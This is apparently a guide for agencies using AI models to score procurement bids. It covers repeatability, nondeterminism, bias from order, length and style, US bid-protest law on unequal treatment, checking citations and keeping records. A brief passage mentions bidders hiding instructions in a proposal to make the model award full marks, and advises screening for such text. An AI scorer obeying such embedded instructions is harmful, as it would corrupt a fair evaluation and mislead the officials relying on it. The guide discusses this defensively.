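Repeatability is separate from accuracy. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is repeatable but inaccurate. An agency can measure repeatability without expert scores, so repeatability is easier to report than accuracy, and the agency may be tempted to report it alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch sent the same requests twice to three inexpensive models, covering 529 judgments on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 13.8% of its verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 12.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 7.4%. The DeepSeek and Gemini models ran at temperature zero, while Luna accepts only a temperature of 1. If an agency's scorer changed its verdicts at Gemini's rate, the lowest of the three, rerunning the 120 findings in the running example would change about nine.

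Stronger models vary too. Lee and colleagues graded 52 AI-written papers four times with each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| All four runs agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| A single item about the scientist's conditions | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| A single item about the paper's honesty | 87.6% | 92.7% |

Claude was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single items but less consistent on whole papers. A paper had to satisfy every item to pass, so one changed answer could change the result, unless the paper was already failing on other items. GPT-6 Astra's changed answers seem to have fallen on such papers more often. Its strictness also helped, because a grader that fails every paper never changes its results, and GPT-6 Astra never passed a paper on both honesty and completeness.

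The same thing can happen when a bid must meet every requirement. If each of Company D's 24 findings independently had a 95% chance of coming out the same way in four runs, there would be a 29% chance that all 24 did. Agencies should measure how often the final result changes as well as how often individual findings do.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organisation RAND that can run some of these tests. The tool repeats requests, changes the spacing of a text, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, and rewrites answers so that the correct verdict is reversed. A person can review each altered text before the test. In a trial of four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none was reliable throughout. The models did worst when scoring student essays from 1 to 6, and better when they only had to answer yes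 or no.

The detailed results need careful reading, partly because most tests used only about ten texts. In the repeat test on the essays, an average of 37.5% of scores matched the expected score. This low figure doesn't necessarily mean poor repeatability, because a model that gave the same wrong score every time would also have done badly. After one kind of spacing change, the models matched the expected score on 35% of the essays, and the researchers concluded that AI judges are sensitive to layout. But the spacing may have had little effect, since the models matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time on unaltered essays. An agency that uses the tool should compare the model's score for each altered proposal with its score for the original.

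### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

The Gemini and DeepSeek models changed some verdicts even at temperature zero, where rounding differences can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced a major source of these differences in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

The order of the additions affects the rounding. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting that number gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting the huge number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

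Servers process many users' requests in batches. The software may split the sums differently depending on the batch's size, which slightly changes the probabilities for every request in it. The company asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued one way and 8 another, and later differences split them further.

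The fix is software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower than the standard software. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version took about 60% longer. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can install such software, and should also keep the hardware and the other software the same. An agency that uses a hosted service has to rely on the provider to do this.

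Identical output would make an AI scorer easier to audit, because an independent person could reproduce its score exactly. But it can also hide how close a decision was. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.51 and "6" a probability of 0.49, a perfectly repeatable scorer returns 7 every time. Some tests are therefore worth running at a higher temperature, even if the agency will use temperature zero in the evaluation.

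### What averaging can and cannot do

Averaging several runs reduces the effect of chance. Suppose an AI scorer's long-run average on a criterion is 7.4 for one proposal and 7.1 for another, and single runs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that a careful panel of experts would score the proposals 7.4 and 7.1.

If the agency runs the scorer once on each proposal, the difference between the two scores averages 0.3 and has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If the variation is normally distributed, the weaker proposal comes out ahead about 34% of the time. If the agency instead averages 25 runs for each proposal, each average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√25, or 0.1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the weaker proposal comes out ahead about 2% of the time.

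Now suppose the scorer dislikes the plain style of the better proposal and takes 0.6 points off. Its long-run average for that proposal falls to 6.8, which is below the other's 7.1. More runs now make things worse:

| Runs averaged for each proposal | Wrong order, no bias | Wrong order, 0.6-point bias against the better proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% |

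With 25 runs, the agency would have a very stable score and almost always the wrong order. A simple formula shows why. If b is the scorer's average severity, s the standard deviation of its errors about particular proposals, r the standard deviation between runs, and k the number of runs, then

average squared error = b² + s² + r²/k

when these errors are independent. More runs shrink only the last term. Comparing the scorer with experts allows the agency to estimate b and subtract it. Nothing so simple removes s, which includes the effect of the plain style.

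In the Portuguese essay data, Sunkavalli found that differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the total variation in scores. Differences in how severely the models scored accounted for 16.7%, and the models' disagreements about particular essays for another 14.3%. Most of the rest came from differences between the essays themselves. For nine of the 12 models, a single run was consistent enough to meet the study's standard, so further runs would have added little.

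Averaging 25 runs for each of the 120 findings is affordable, but it produces 25 written findings for every score, and they may give different reasons. An agency could show the panel the finding from a run close to the average, together with the range of scores. The panel would know from a range of 5 to 8 that the criterion or the proposal is hard to interpret. Even a perfectly measured gap of 0.3 points does not explain why one company is better. The Air Force lost the R&K protest after relying on a precise difference in points without explaining the reasons for it.

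### How much human evaluators disagree

Expecting an AI scorer to match an expert exactly would be unfair, because other experts do not. On a set of 258 essays by people learning English, trained raters gave the same level as their colleague only 51% of the time, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. Three inexpensive language models matched the raters' average, rounded to a whole level, 14% to 30% of the time. A different kind of model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers and writes no explanation, reached 51%. On answers to general questions, the language models matched the average rating more often than individual raters matched one another, but so did a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a person had written the answer.

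The fairest comparison uses two experts who score separately. The agency measures how far the AI's scores typically are from the first expert's, and how far the second expert's are from the first's. Sunkavalli did this with the four sets of English essays. On a set marked from 1 to 6, the two humans were typically 0.63 points apart, while the best model was 0.85 points from the human mark. The humans also did better on two of the other sets, and the best model did slightly better on the fourth.

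Those raters had been trained to apply a shared scale. A procurement panel that has just met might well disagree more, which would make it easier for an AI scorer to pass the comparison. If the two experts' scores in the agency's test are often three points apart, the agency probably needs to rewrite the rubric before anyone uses it, with or without AI.

A second AI model cannot replace the second expert. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. When they examined the mistakes one probability-based model was most confident about, language models from three other companies had repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of the human ratings were disputed, so some of these may not have been mistakes. Even so, three models agreeing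 on a score of 6 is much weaker evidence than three experts reaching it independently. Taking the middle verdict of three models also did not significantly improve on the best single model.

### Freezing the version

A test result applies only to the version the agency tested. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and average scores changed significantly in every pair.

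| Change of model | Change in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

An agency could not have predicted the direction of these changes from the version numbers. If it scored Companies A, B and C with Sonnet 4.5 and then D and E with Sonnet 4.6, a shift of this size would lower the scores of D and E by more than a point on a scale of 1 to 10.

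A model's name may not be enough to identify it. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated some requests to DeepSeek's model after eight days, using the same undated model name and identical text. About 20% of the verdicts changed. The service's token counts also changed for nearly all the texts, so something about the service was different. The researchers had reached the model through an intermediary that spreads requests over many providers, and its mix of providers had shifted. An agency should therefore ask for a dated version from a named provider. It should also hold constant the prompt, the temperature, the requested amount of reasoning, the answer format, and any software that selects excerpts from the proposals.

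Rescoring a small set of past proposals can reveal changes that the provider doesn't announce. The agency scores the set when it freezes the version, just before it scores the bids, and after it finishes scoring them. In Sunkavalli's data, comparing scores for the same 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger changes in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change reliably took about 100 essays. The agency should compare the scores themselves, because a correlation can stay the same while every score falls.

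Providers also withdraw models. One of the 12 became unavailable to Sunkavalli after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones. The agency should ask how long the provider will keep its version available, allowing for the evaluation, a protest and possibly a second evaluation. It should also decide in advance what to do if the version becomes unavailable after only some of the bids have been scored. The panel could finish without the tool, provided it also reviews the earlier proposals in the same way, or the agency could test a replacement and score all five proposals again.

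## Checking that every submission is treated alike

An agency that scores all five proposals with the same frozen model and prompt can still treat them unequally. The AI scorer might accept a vague promise from Company B but require a detailed plan from Company D. The panel might soften a harsh finding about B but not the matching one about D. Each finding could look reasonable next to its own proposal, so someone has to read the findings side by side. US reviewers use two tests for unequal treatment, and which one a losing bidder has to meet depends partly on the forum hearing the challenge.

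### The two legal tests

The narrower test comes from a dispute over hospital furniture. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) scored proposals against 33 yes-or-no questions and gave two points for each question a bidder adequately addressed. A bidder needed 40 points to remain eligible. Office Design Group got 12 and complained that rivals with similar proposals had passed.

Reyna (2020), in *Office Design Group v. United States*, wrote for the Federal Circuit that a protester can succeed in two ways. It can show that the agency unreasonably marked it down for deficiencies "substantively indistinguishable" from, or nearly identical to, those in other proposals. Or it can show that the agency inconsistently applied an objective requirement, such as a page limit or a deadline. If it shows neither, the court should dismiss the claim to avoid second-guessing technical ratings.

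Most of Office Design's comparisons failed because the proposals differed. For instance, the winners had described the hardware and software their designers would use, and Office Design had not. But the court found unequal treatment in two places. Neither Office Design nor one of the winners, A. Pomerantz, had explained how it would catalogue the VA's property or what materials would protect that property during installation, yet the VA gave Pomerantz six points and Office Design none. Office Design still lost the case because six more points would have raised its score only to 18.

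The opinion refers to deficiencies, but a bidder can also use the test when an agency praises a feature in a rival's bid and gives the bidder no credit for the same feature. *Office Design At The Protest Fora* (Bleicher, Castellano and Joo, 2023) describes a 2022 Court of Federal Claims ruling that the inquiry is the same for strengths, weaknesses and deficiencies.

Under its broader test, GAO checks whether the agency read one proposal generously and another strictly. *Lockheed Martin Information Systems* (2003) concerned a contract to run nearly all the computing of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD chose Electronic Data Systems (EDS), although Lockheed's bid was lower. HUD's evaluators resolved doubts about EDS's proposal in its favour and credited it with services that its wording did not support, but they wanted Lockheed's proposal to contain an explicit commitment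 within the "four corners" of each section. They concluded that Lockheed had carefully worded one section to avoid supplying certain software, although Lockheed pointed to other sections and a product list that it said included the software.

It was improper for HUD to hold one proposal to a more exacting standard than the other. GAO did not decide whether HUD should have read both generously or both strictly.

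HUD also tried to defend an error by saying it had made the same one for both companies. Bidders had to give small businesses at least 35% of the contract's value, and HUD had left certain incentive payments out of the calculation for both. Once GAO included them, EDS fell below 35% and Lockheed did not. An agency therefore can't rely on having used the same prompt for everyone. If the AI scorer misapplies a requirement the same way for all five proposals, the mistake helps only the companies that don't meet it.

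The Court of Federal Claims must follow the Federal Circuit's test for unequal treatment, which few protesters have met. As of January 2023, Bleicher and colleagues knew of only one published decision in which the court had found that a protester met it. The court has since made at least one more such finding, in Massman Construction (2026). According to Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Federal Bid Protest Standard of Review and Disparate Treatment With Ratings*, the Army Corps of Engineers had scored the protester's document control system below the winner's, although the two were technically the same. The court sent the decision back for the Corps to justify the difference or explain why the winner's cheaper but technically inferior proposal was the best value.

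GAO uses both tests. For example, it rejected a claim against the State Department because the competing quotations were not substantively indistinguishable. But Bleicher and colleagues counted at least ten GAO rulings since 2003 that sustained protests because an agency had applied different levels of scrutiny to competing bidders. An agency should prepare for the broader test, since a disappointed bidder can usually choose to protest at GAO.

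### How the choice of test decided Amentum's training claim

In the Amentum case, the Defense Intelligence Agency credited GDIT's training programme for "upskilling" the current workforce and marked down Amentum, the incumbent, on its own programme for not mentioning upskilling. The agency had recorded both companies' oral presentations.

The agency argued that Amentum could not prove unequal treatment unless every relevant element of its proposal was identical to GDIT's. Owen (2026) writes in *January 2026 Bid Protest Sustain of the Month* that the agency cited GAO decisions that use the "substantively indistinguishable" test. Owen is a consultant at the law firm that represented Amentum. Two of the three lawyers who had described GAO's broader test in 2023 represented GDIT in the protest.

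GAO applied the broader test. The recordings showed that both companies had proposed comprehensive approaches to developing the workforce, and that Amentum had used the word "upskilling" about four minutes into its presentation. The agency's explanation for crediting one programme and faulting the other mostly repeated the evaluators' conclusions. GAO could not tell whether the different findings came from differences between the proposals or from a stricter reading of Amentum's, and it sustained the protest.

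In court, that uncertainty would probably have hurt Amentum, which would have had to show first that the two programmes were nearly identical. At GAO it hurt the agency. (Amentum might still have won in court by another route, because a finding that it never mentioned upskilling was simply wrong.)

An AI scorer could produce the same pair of findings by recognising B's "regular coaching" as upskilling but looking for the word "upskilling" in D's proposal. To challenge this, D would have to point to an inconsistency that specific. SOS International also alleged unequal treatment in its initial protest, saying there was no evidence that the agency had scrutinised both companies equally. GAO dismissed that allegation because SOS International gave no example.

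### Differences that justify different scores

Equal treatment doesn't require equal scores. In GAO's *Veros Real Estate Solutions, LLC* (2026), two companies offered the VA software for reviewing home appraisals. Both needed to show that the industry used their valuation models. Lynch, the winner, wrote that its subcontractor served "16 of the top 20 mortgage lenders" and got a significant strength. Veros wrote that "top national lenders, credit unions and banks" used its model and got no such credit. GAO accepted the difference because only Lynch had given a figure. (Veros won its protest on another ground, the VA's poor assessment of Lynch's past work.)

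Veros also complained that the VA had looked at four past-performance reports for Lynch's team but only two for Veros. GAO rejected that argument too, because the solicitation didn't require an equal number. Giving every bidder the same amount of attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for treating them alike.

An agency's scores are harder to defend when it can't explain why a difference between bids matters. The Army gave one company a strength partly for keeping 95% of its staff, but gave no such credit to DigiFlight, which reported 96%. GAO sustained the protest, and according to PubKGroup, the Army had never explained the distinction. In a Department of Justice purchase, the winner got credit for planning to keep all the existing contractor's staff. The protester had made a similar commitment at least five times, but the evaluators doubted it because of one phrase, "as many personnel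 as practicable", which the protester had copied from the department's own description of the work. PubKGroup reports that GAO found the fixation on this phrase irrational.

Omissions need the same comparison. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave Battelle a weakness for not describing how it would study one kind of immune cell in influenza infections. The winner had also left this out but got no weakness for it. The agency argued that two other weaknesses it had given the winner covered the omission. GAO did not accept this because, as SmallGovCon explains, those weaknesses concerned the winner's research methods. This one inconsistency was enough for Battelle to win its protest.

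An AI scorer is likely to make this kind of mistake, because it may report a missing item in one proposal and not mention that the next proposal lacks it too. A reviewer who compares only the reported findings would miss the mistake. For every weakness based on an omission, someone also has to check whether the other four proposals contain the missing item.

### Irrelevant features that change a model's choices

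Both legal tests concern what bidders offer, so a bidder should not gain from its position in a list or from a writing style that the model rates more highly. Experiments have found that position and style can affect a model's assessments considerably, though mostly with older models and texts much shorter than a proposal.

Order has a large effect when a model compares two texts in one prompt. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models chose the CV listed first 63.5% of the time and the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, although each CV had appeared with both kinds of name. When the models rated CVs one at a time, the name had a negligible effect. This favours the set-up in the running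 example, where the AI scorer sees one proposal per request, over a tool that ranks proposals against each other.

Length can matter even more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues examined a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges pairs of chatbot answers. They compared a model's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3%, against a 50% baseline for unchanged instructions. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Some longer answers were probably better, so not all of the difference was bias. A procurement panel also has to distinguish useful detail, such as Lynch's "16 of the top 20", from padding, such as two more paragraphs about commitment to excellence.

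Models also tend to score text higher when a model wrote it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates whose CVs came from the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. Simple measures targeting the model's ability to identify its own writing cut the bias by more than half. B could therefore gain an advantage over D just because B's proposal writers used the same model as the agency.

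A model that prefers its own text may be right, because a good model may write better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was more often justified, but when a strong model's own answer was wrong, it could be especially likely to prefer it. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem. A staffing plan has no answer key, so a panel would find it harder to tell whether a model's preference was justified.

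These percentages indicate what an agency should test in its own AI scorer, but they don't convert into points on a 1-to-10 scale for bids.

### A table for each criterion

The cheapest check is to put all the findings under one criterion in a table and read down it. In the running example, the agency would make 24 such tables. The one for staff training might look like this:

| Company | What the proposal offers | Where it appears | Panel's finding | How the panel dealt with doubt |
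|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training once a year | Section 3 | None | No doubt arose |
| B | "Regular" training | Section 3 | Strength | Read "regular" as quarterly |
| C | Quarterly training | Section 3 | Strength | No doubt arose |
| D | Quarterly training | Staffing appendix | Weakness: no training offered | Did not look outside section 3 |
| E | No training | Nowhere | Weakness: no training offered | Searched section 3 and the appendix |

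D could use this table under either test. D offered the same training as C, so it could claim that the two features were substantively indistinguishable. It could also claim that the panel read its proposal more strictly than B's and E's, because the panel gave B the benefit of the doubt and searched E's appendix. If the solicitation told bidders to describe training in section 3, the panel could refuse to credit D's appendix, as long as it applied the same rule to everyone. The panel would still have to explain why it accepted B's "regular" as good enough.

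The last column takes the most work and is the most useful, because the other four often don't show how generously somebody read the proposal. Evaluators should fill it in while they score, since they may later forget why they accepted a vague phrase.

For format checks, the table should show the rule and the measurement for each proposal. If the software cuts every file at 250 pages but the solicitation allows 300, it drops the end of any proposal longer than 250 pages and keeps shorter ones whole.

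A submission may also contain text meant to sway the model, such as a hidden instruction to award full marks. The record should show that the agency screened every file for such text.

### Rescoring without names and in another order

To test whether company names affect the scores, an engineer can replace them with neutral labels and score the proposals again. The engineer also has to replace product names, email addresses and the names of well-known managers. Some companies will still be easy to recognise, such as an incumbent that writes about "our eight years on this contract". Evaluators also can't judge a company's past performance without knowing which company it is.

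Swapping B's and D's names is a cleaner test than removing them because it leaves the amount of information unchanged. If single runs typically vary by about half a point, a half-point difference between the averages of 25 runs of each version is hard to attribute to chance.

The order of the bidders can't affect the scores if the AI scores each proposal in a new conversation. If the software keeps earlier proposals in the same conversation, order can matter, so the engineer should rescore the proposals in a different order and check that the average scores stay the same. A tool that compares two proposals in one prompt should make every comparison twice, switching which proposal comes first. If the preferred proposal changes with the order, the agency should record no preference.

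Human evaluators may also become stricter or more lenient as they score. A panel can rotate which company it scores first from one criterion to the next. Over 24 criteria, each of the five companies would then be scored first four or five times.

A similar test checks whether writing style affects the AI's scores. Someone rewrites D's passage on training in B's style, without adding or removing any commitment, and a colleague checks that the meaning is the same. If the average score rises by 0.7 points, the AI is giving higher scores for the writing. Testing a sample of findings is enough to reveal a general preference. The agency can run most of these tests on old proposals before bids arrive, then repeat a few on the real ones.

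### Moving a passage from one proposal to another

Suppose B and D describe equivalent training, but the AI scorer gives B almost two points more. The engineer makes a copy of each proposal with the other company's training passage in it, adjusting names and cross-references, and scores all four versions 25 times. The averages might be:

| | With B's training passage | With D's training passage |
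|---|---|---|
| Rest of the proposal from B | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Rest of the proposal from D | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Changing the training passage moves the score by only 0.1 points, while changing the rest of the proposal moves it by 1.6, so the passage explains little of the difference in scores. The panel would have to look for a reason elsewhere in the two proposals. B may have named qualified trainers in another section, which would be a good reason for the higher score. If the panel finds nothing relevant, B's proposal may be benefiting from a halo effect or from its style.

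If B's passage instead scored about 7.8 in either proposal and D's about 6.1, the cause would lie in the passages. Someone would then compare them line by line and might find that B's mentions a monthly test that D's lacks, or that B's differs only in using a fashionable word. In that second case, the engineer can add the word to D's passage and score it again.

These swaps can mislead if the new passage contradicts the rest of the proposal. For example, a training plan for 40 people might lower the score of a proposal that offers 25 simply because the numbers conflict. The altered copies also contain two companies' confidential material. The agency should mark them as test files, keep them with the source selection records, and make sure no evaluator mistakes one for a real bid.

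The swap explains a difference in the AI scorer's output, but it can't establish that the panel treated the companies alike, because the panel may have changed the scores afterwards. The table for each criterion therefore has to include the panel's final findings as well as the AI's proposals.

### What 240 comparisons produce

Five companies form ten pairs, so checking each pair on 24 criteria takes 240 comparisons. An agency might use software to screen them. The software would flag a comparison when the cited passages appear equivalent but the findings or scores differ, or when one company got credit for something vaguer than its rival offered.

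If the screen wrongly flags 5% of the comparisons in which treatment was equal, it will flag about 12 of the 240 pairs even when nothing is wrong. If the false alarms were independent, the chance of no flags would be 0.95^240, or about 1 in 220,000. They aren't fully independent, because each finding appears in four comparisons, so one odd finding can set off several flags. The expected number is still 12, but the actual number will vary more from one purchase to the next than it would if the false alarms were independent.

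Twelve flags are therefore no evidence of unfairness. If the agency had treated companies unequally in six comparisons, and the screen catches 80% of such cases, it would flag about 4.8 of the six, plus 5% of the other 234, or 11.7. Fewer than a third of the roughly 16 or 17 flags would be real. Because that total would look much like one from a fair evaluation, the agency has to read every flag.

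A similar screen of the 24 comparisons between B and D would also give D's lawyers about one false alarm on average, even if the panel had treated the two companies identically. They would need to check the passages behind any flagged comparison before basing a protest on it.

Making the screen less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more real cases. Reading 12 extra pairs of passages might take an afternoon, which is much less work than repeating the evaluation after a protest. If the screen is itself a language model, it may miss the same problems as the AI scorer, even when it comes from another company, so the panel should also read some comparisons that the screen did not flag. If 3 of 30 randomly chosen unflagged pairs show unequal treatment, there may be more than 20 others like them in the evaluation.

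### Resolving and recording the flags

Two people should look at each flag, and at least one should not have written the findings. It helps to give them the criterion and the two passages first, without names or scores. They can then work through the flag as follows:

1. **Compare what the companies offer.** If there is a difference that matters under the criterion, write it down and cite both passages. "B's proposal is more detailed" is too vague, whereas "B names the four trainers and D names none" can be checked.
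2. **Compare how the panel read them.** Check whether it searched the same parts of both proposals and gave both the same benefit of the doubt.
3. **Choose one standard if the readings differ.** The solicitation may settle this. If it doesn't, the panel can read both generously or both strictly, but it should decide without looking at which choice helps the leading company.
4. **Apply that standard to all five proposals.** Raising D's score to match B's may leave A or E worse off for the same reason.
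5. **Trace the effect.** Update any rating, comparison or draft decision that used the old finding.

For the training flag, the panel might write: "B and D both offer recurring training. The panel credited B's 'regular' training but did not read D's appendix. It has now read the appendices of all five proposals. It has withdrawn D's weakness and given D the same strength as C. It has also withdrawn B's strength because 'regular' does not specify a frequency." The entry should also include the date, the reviewers' names and the scores before and after the change.

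An agency that finds unequal treatment is better off correcting it openly than defending it. The Defense Logistics Agency first rejected a bid from Oakland Consulting Group as deficient and chose Advantaged Solutions for a software order. It then found that it had wrongly given the two companies different technical ratings, withdrew the decision and chose Oakland's $130 million offer. Advantaged Solutions protested, but the Court of Federal Claims upheld the change because the agency had explained the error, how it arose and why the new result was rational, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOD Agency Correctly Addressed Disparity Before Software Award* (2026).

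For a single finding, the panel can make its own judgment and record it. It should not resolve any flag by rewriting the prompt and rerunning the AI scorer until the two scores match, because it has read the proposals by then and a new prompt could change unflagged companies' scores under the same criterion. If the tests reveal a general bias, such as a preference for B's writing style, the agency should set aside the AI's scores for all five companies and have people score the affected criteria.

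Reviewers will still disagree about some flags. One may think that B's on-site engineer is much better than D's on-call engineer, while another may see little difference. The panel can keep different scores for the two bids if it explains what the agency gains from having someone on site. It should not leave the flag open, because D's lawyers may later obtain the log, and an unanswered question about equal treatment would give them a specific example to use in a challenge.

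## Writing the reasons for each score and keeping the record

The equality check compares findings with one another, so it is only as reliable as those findings. Each finding needs a written reason that a stranger could check against the proposal. The agency must also keep the files that show where the reason came from.

### A form for one finding

Here is a completed form for Company D in the running example. The quotations are invented, like the rest of that procurement.

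| Part of the finding | Entry for Company D |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Criterion 9: "The agency will assess the handover plan, including the experience of the named handover manager." |
| Exact passage and page | Page 61: "A senior member of our team will lead the transition." The staffing table on page 88 lists 14 people, none with a handover role. |
| What it shows | D promises that someone will lead the handover but does not say who. |
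| Why it matters | The agency cannot judge that person's experience. A poor handover could leave the help desk without trained staff in its first weeks, so this is a weakness. |
| Who checked it | Evaluator 2 read pages 58–64 and 88 on 12 May, before seeing the AI's finding or score. Evaluator 1 confirmed the finding on 13 May. |
| Whether the AI proposed it | Yes, on 11 May. The AI wrote "D offers no handover plan". That is false, because pages 58–64 contain one, and the panel rewrote the finding. |

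The panel still has to explain the score. It might add that D gets a 6 because the plan is otherwise complete, and that evaluator 3 preferred a 7 because D has managed similar handovers before. Without that sentence, the agency would have the same problem as Lancashire County Council, whose notes did not explain how its panel reached the agreed scores.

The evaluator should quote the passage and give its page number in the bidder's own file, since software that converts the file may number the pages differently. When the finding is that something is missing, the evaluator lists the places searched instead.

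If the agency later discovers a fault in the AI scorer, it can use the last row to pick out the findings that began with the model and recheck them.

The evaluators in GAO's *Government Acquisitions, Inc* (2009) wrote findings much like this one. The case concerned a $170 million order for computer equipment at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The statement of work made the contractor responsible for keeping the technology up to date throughout the contract, but one bidder's offer assumed that "USCIS shall manage the technology refresh for year 2 and beyond". The evaluators cited the requirement, described the assumption and concluded that the bidder did not understand what the agency needed. GAO upheld the evaluation.

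GAO also said that an agency need not write a narrative for every rating. In that case, the evaluators had explained each "unacceptable" and "outstanding" rating. An agency with 120 findings could likewise complete the full form for those that affect a rating or the award decision and write a shorter entry for the rest.

### The obsolete network in the Amentum case

A finding can have a precise citation and still be wrong. In the Amentum competition, the Defense Intelligence Agency asked every bidder the same questions and recorded the spoken answers. SOS International received one negative finding, for its answer to question 2.f, about its expertise with systems that carry video in the field. The evaluators wrote that the company had cited CENTRIXS, a network for sharing classified information. They believed the company meant a version used in Afghanistan, which had been out of service for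 more than eight years. Their report identified both the question and the relevant section of the solicitation.

SOS International denied mentioning CENTRIXS in that answer. The agency replied with a statement from the head of the evaluation team repeating the finding. It also argued that every version of the network was obsolete at the command in question, but it did not point to any moment in the recording. GAO listened to the answer of about four and a half minutes and heard no reference to CENTRIXS or Afghanistan.

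SOS International did name the network once, a few minutes later, when it answered question 2.h about IT problems and gave CENTRIXS as an example of a network it could help maintain. The winner, GDIT, argued that this supported the finding. GAO was not persuaded, because the agency had relied on the answer to 2.f, and GAO did not see how the later remark would support the criticism anyway. The mistake had already affected the award decision, in which the official wrote that SOS International might need government training on current systems.

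GAO's reasoning did not depend on how the mistake arose, so it would probably treat an AI's invented finding the same way. It would look at the cited page, find nothing there and ask what else in the record supported the finding. An agency that could produce only the model's output would be repeating its own conclusion, as the head of the evaluation team did.

The case also shows why evaluators need to check where a cited phrase appears in the proposal, as well as whether it appears. An AI scorer might take a real phrase from D's section on maintenance and cite it as D's answer on security. Someone who searched the whole proposal for the phrase would find it and might approve the scorer's finding.

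### How many errors a citation check has to catch

At the independent 2% error rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the 120 findings is false is 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91%. A check that catches most of the errors lowers the risk less than one might expect:

| Share of false findings caught | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 91% |
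| 80% | 0.48 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 95% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.024 | 2% |

Ordinary software can do the simplest part of the check, which is comparing each quotation with the text of the cited page. This should catch nearly every invented quotation, apart from problems with badly scanned pages. But it would have accepted a finding that quoted SOS International's real remark about CENTRIXS as proof of outdated expertise, because it can't check whether a quotation supports the conclusion. It also can't confirm that something is missing.

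A second language model can attempt both, but the evidence is mixed and comes from similar tasks. GPT-4o largely missed the invented citations in the Polish examination experiment. The newer grader of AI-written research papers did well on definite questions, and whether page 61 names a manager is one. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second model's approval adds less than a second person's.

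People do not reliably check AI output by default. The Polish examiners caught the false citations, but they were experts marking only three judgments. The innovation screeners deferred more to an AI that gave written reasons. Protesters also file AI-written documents without checking them properly, even though they have good reason to check. Burr & Forman refers to "countless" GAO filings with invented legal and factual citations.

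An agency can estimate what share of false findings its own panel would catch by planting errors in findings about old proposals. It might mix 30 false findings with a larger number of true ones and ask the evaluators to check them all. Some of the false findings should invent a fact, some cite the wrong page, and some use a real quotation that doesn't support the conclusion. If the evaluators catch all 30, the agency can be 95% confident that they catch at least about 90% of such errors. Showing with the same confidence that they catch at least 98% would take about 150 planted errors with none missed. The agency should also count how many true findings the evaluators reject, since an evaluator who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should not plant errors in a live evaluation, where one might end up in the award decision.

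A second checker helps most when they cannot see whether the first approved the finding. If each catches 90% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 99%, but in practice both will tend to miss the same plausible-looking errors. As with scoring, it helps if the checker records a view of the passage before seeing the AI's finding. At five minutes each, 120 findings would take one person ten hours, which is not much for a contract worth millions.

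### What to keep

The form records the result of the panel's work. To let someone else trace how an AI-proposed finding came about, the agency also needs the following:

| What to keep | Why someone may need it |
|---|---|
| Each submission as the bidder sent it, and the text the model received | The conversion software may have dropped the staffing table on page 88, so that the model reported missing names |
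| Every version of the prompt, including the rubric and any standing instructions | To see whether the prompt added a requirement or changed after bids arrived |
| Settings, and the software that selects excerpts | To repeat the run |
| The provider, the dated model version and the time of each request | To detect a change of model partway through the evaluation |
| Every run, including failed and discarded ones | To show that nobody reran the scorer until it gave a convenient answer |
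| The raw output, with any reasoning text the provider supplies | To see what the panel saw before anyone edited it |
| Human edits, with the name, time and reason | To show where the panel used its own judgment |
| Dissents | To explain how the panel settled a disagreement |
| Access logs | To confirm that evaluators recorded their own views before opening the AI's |

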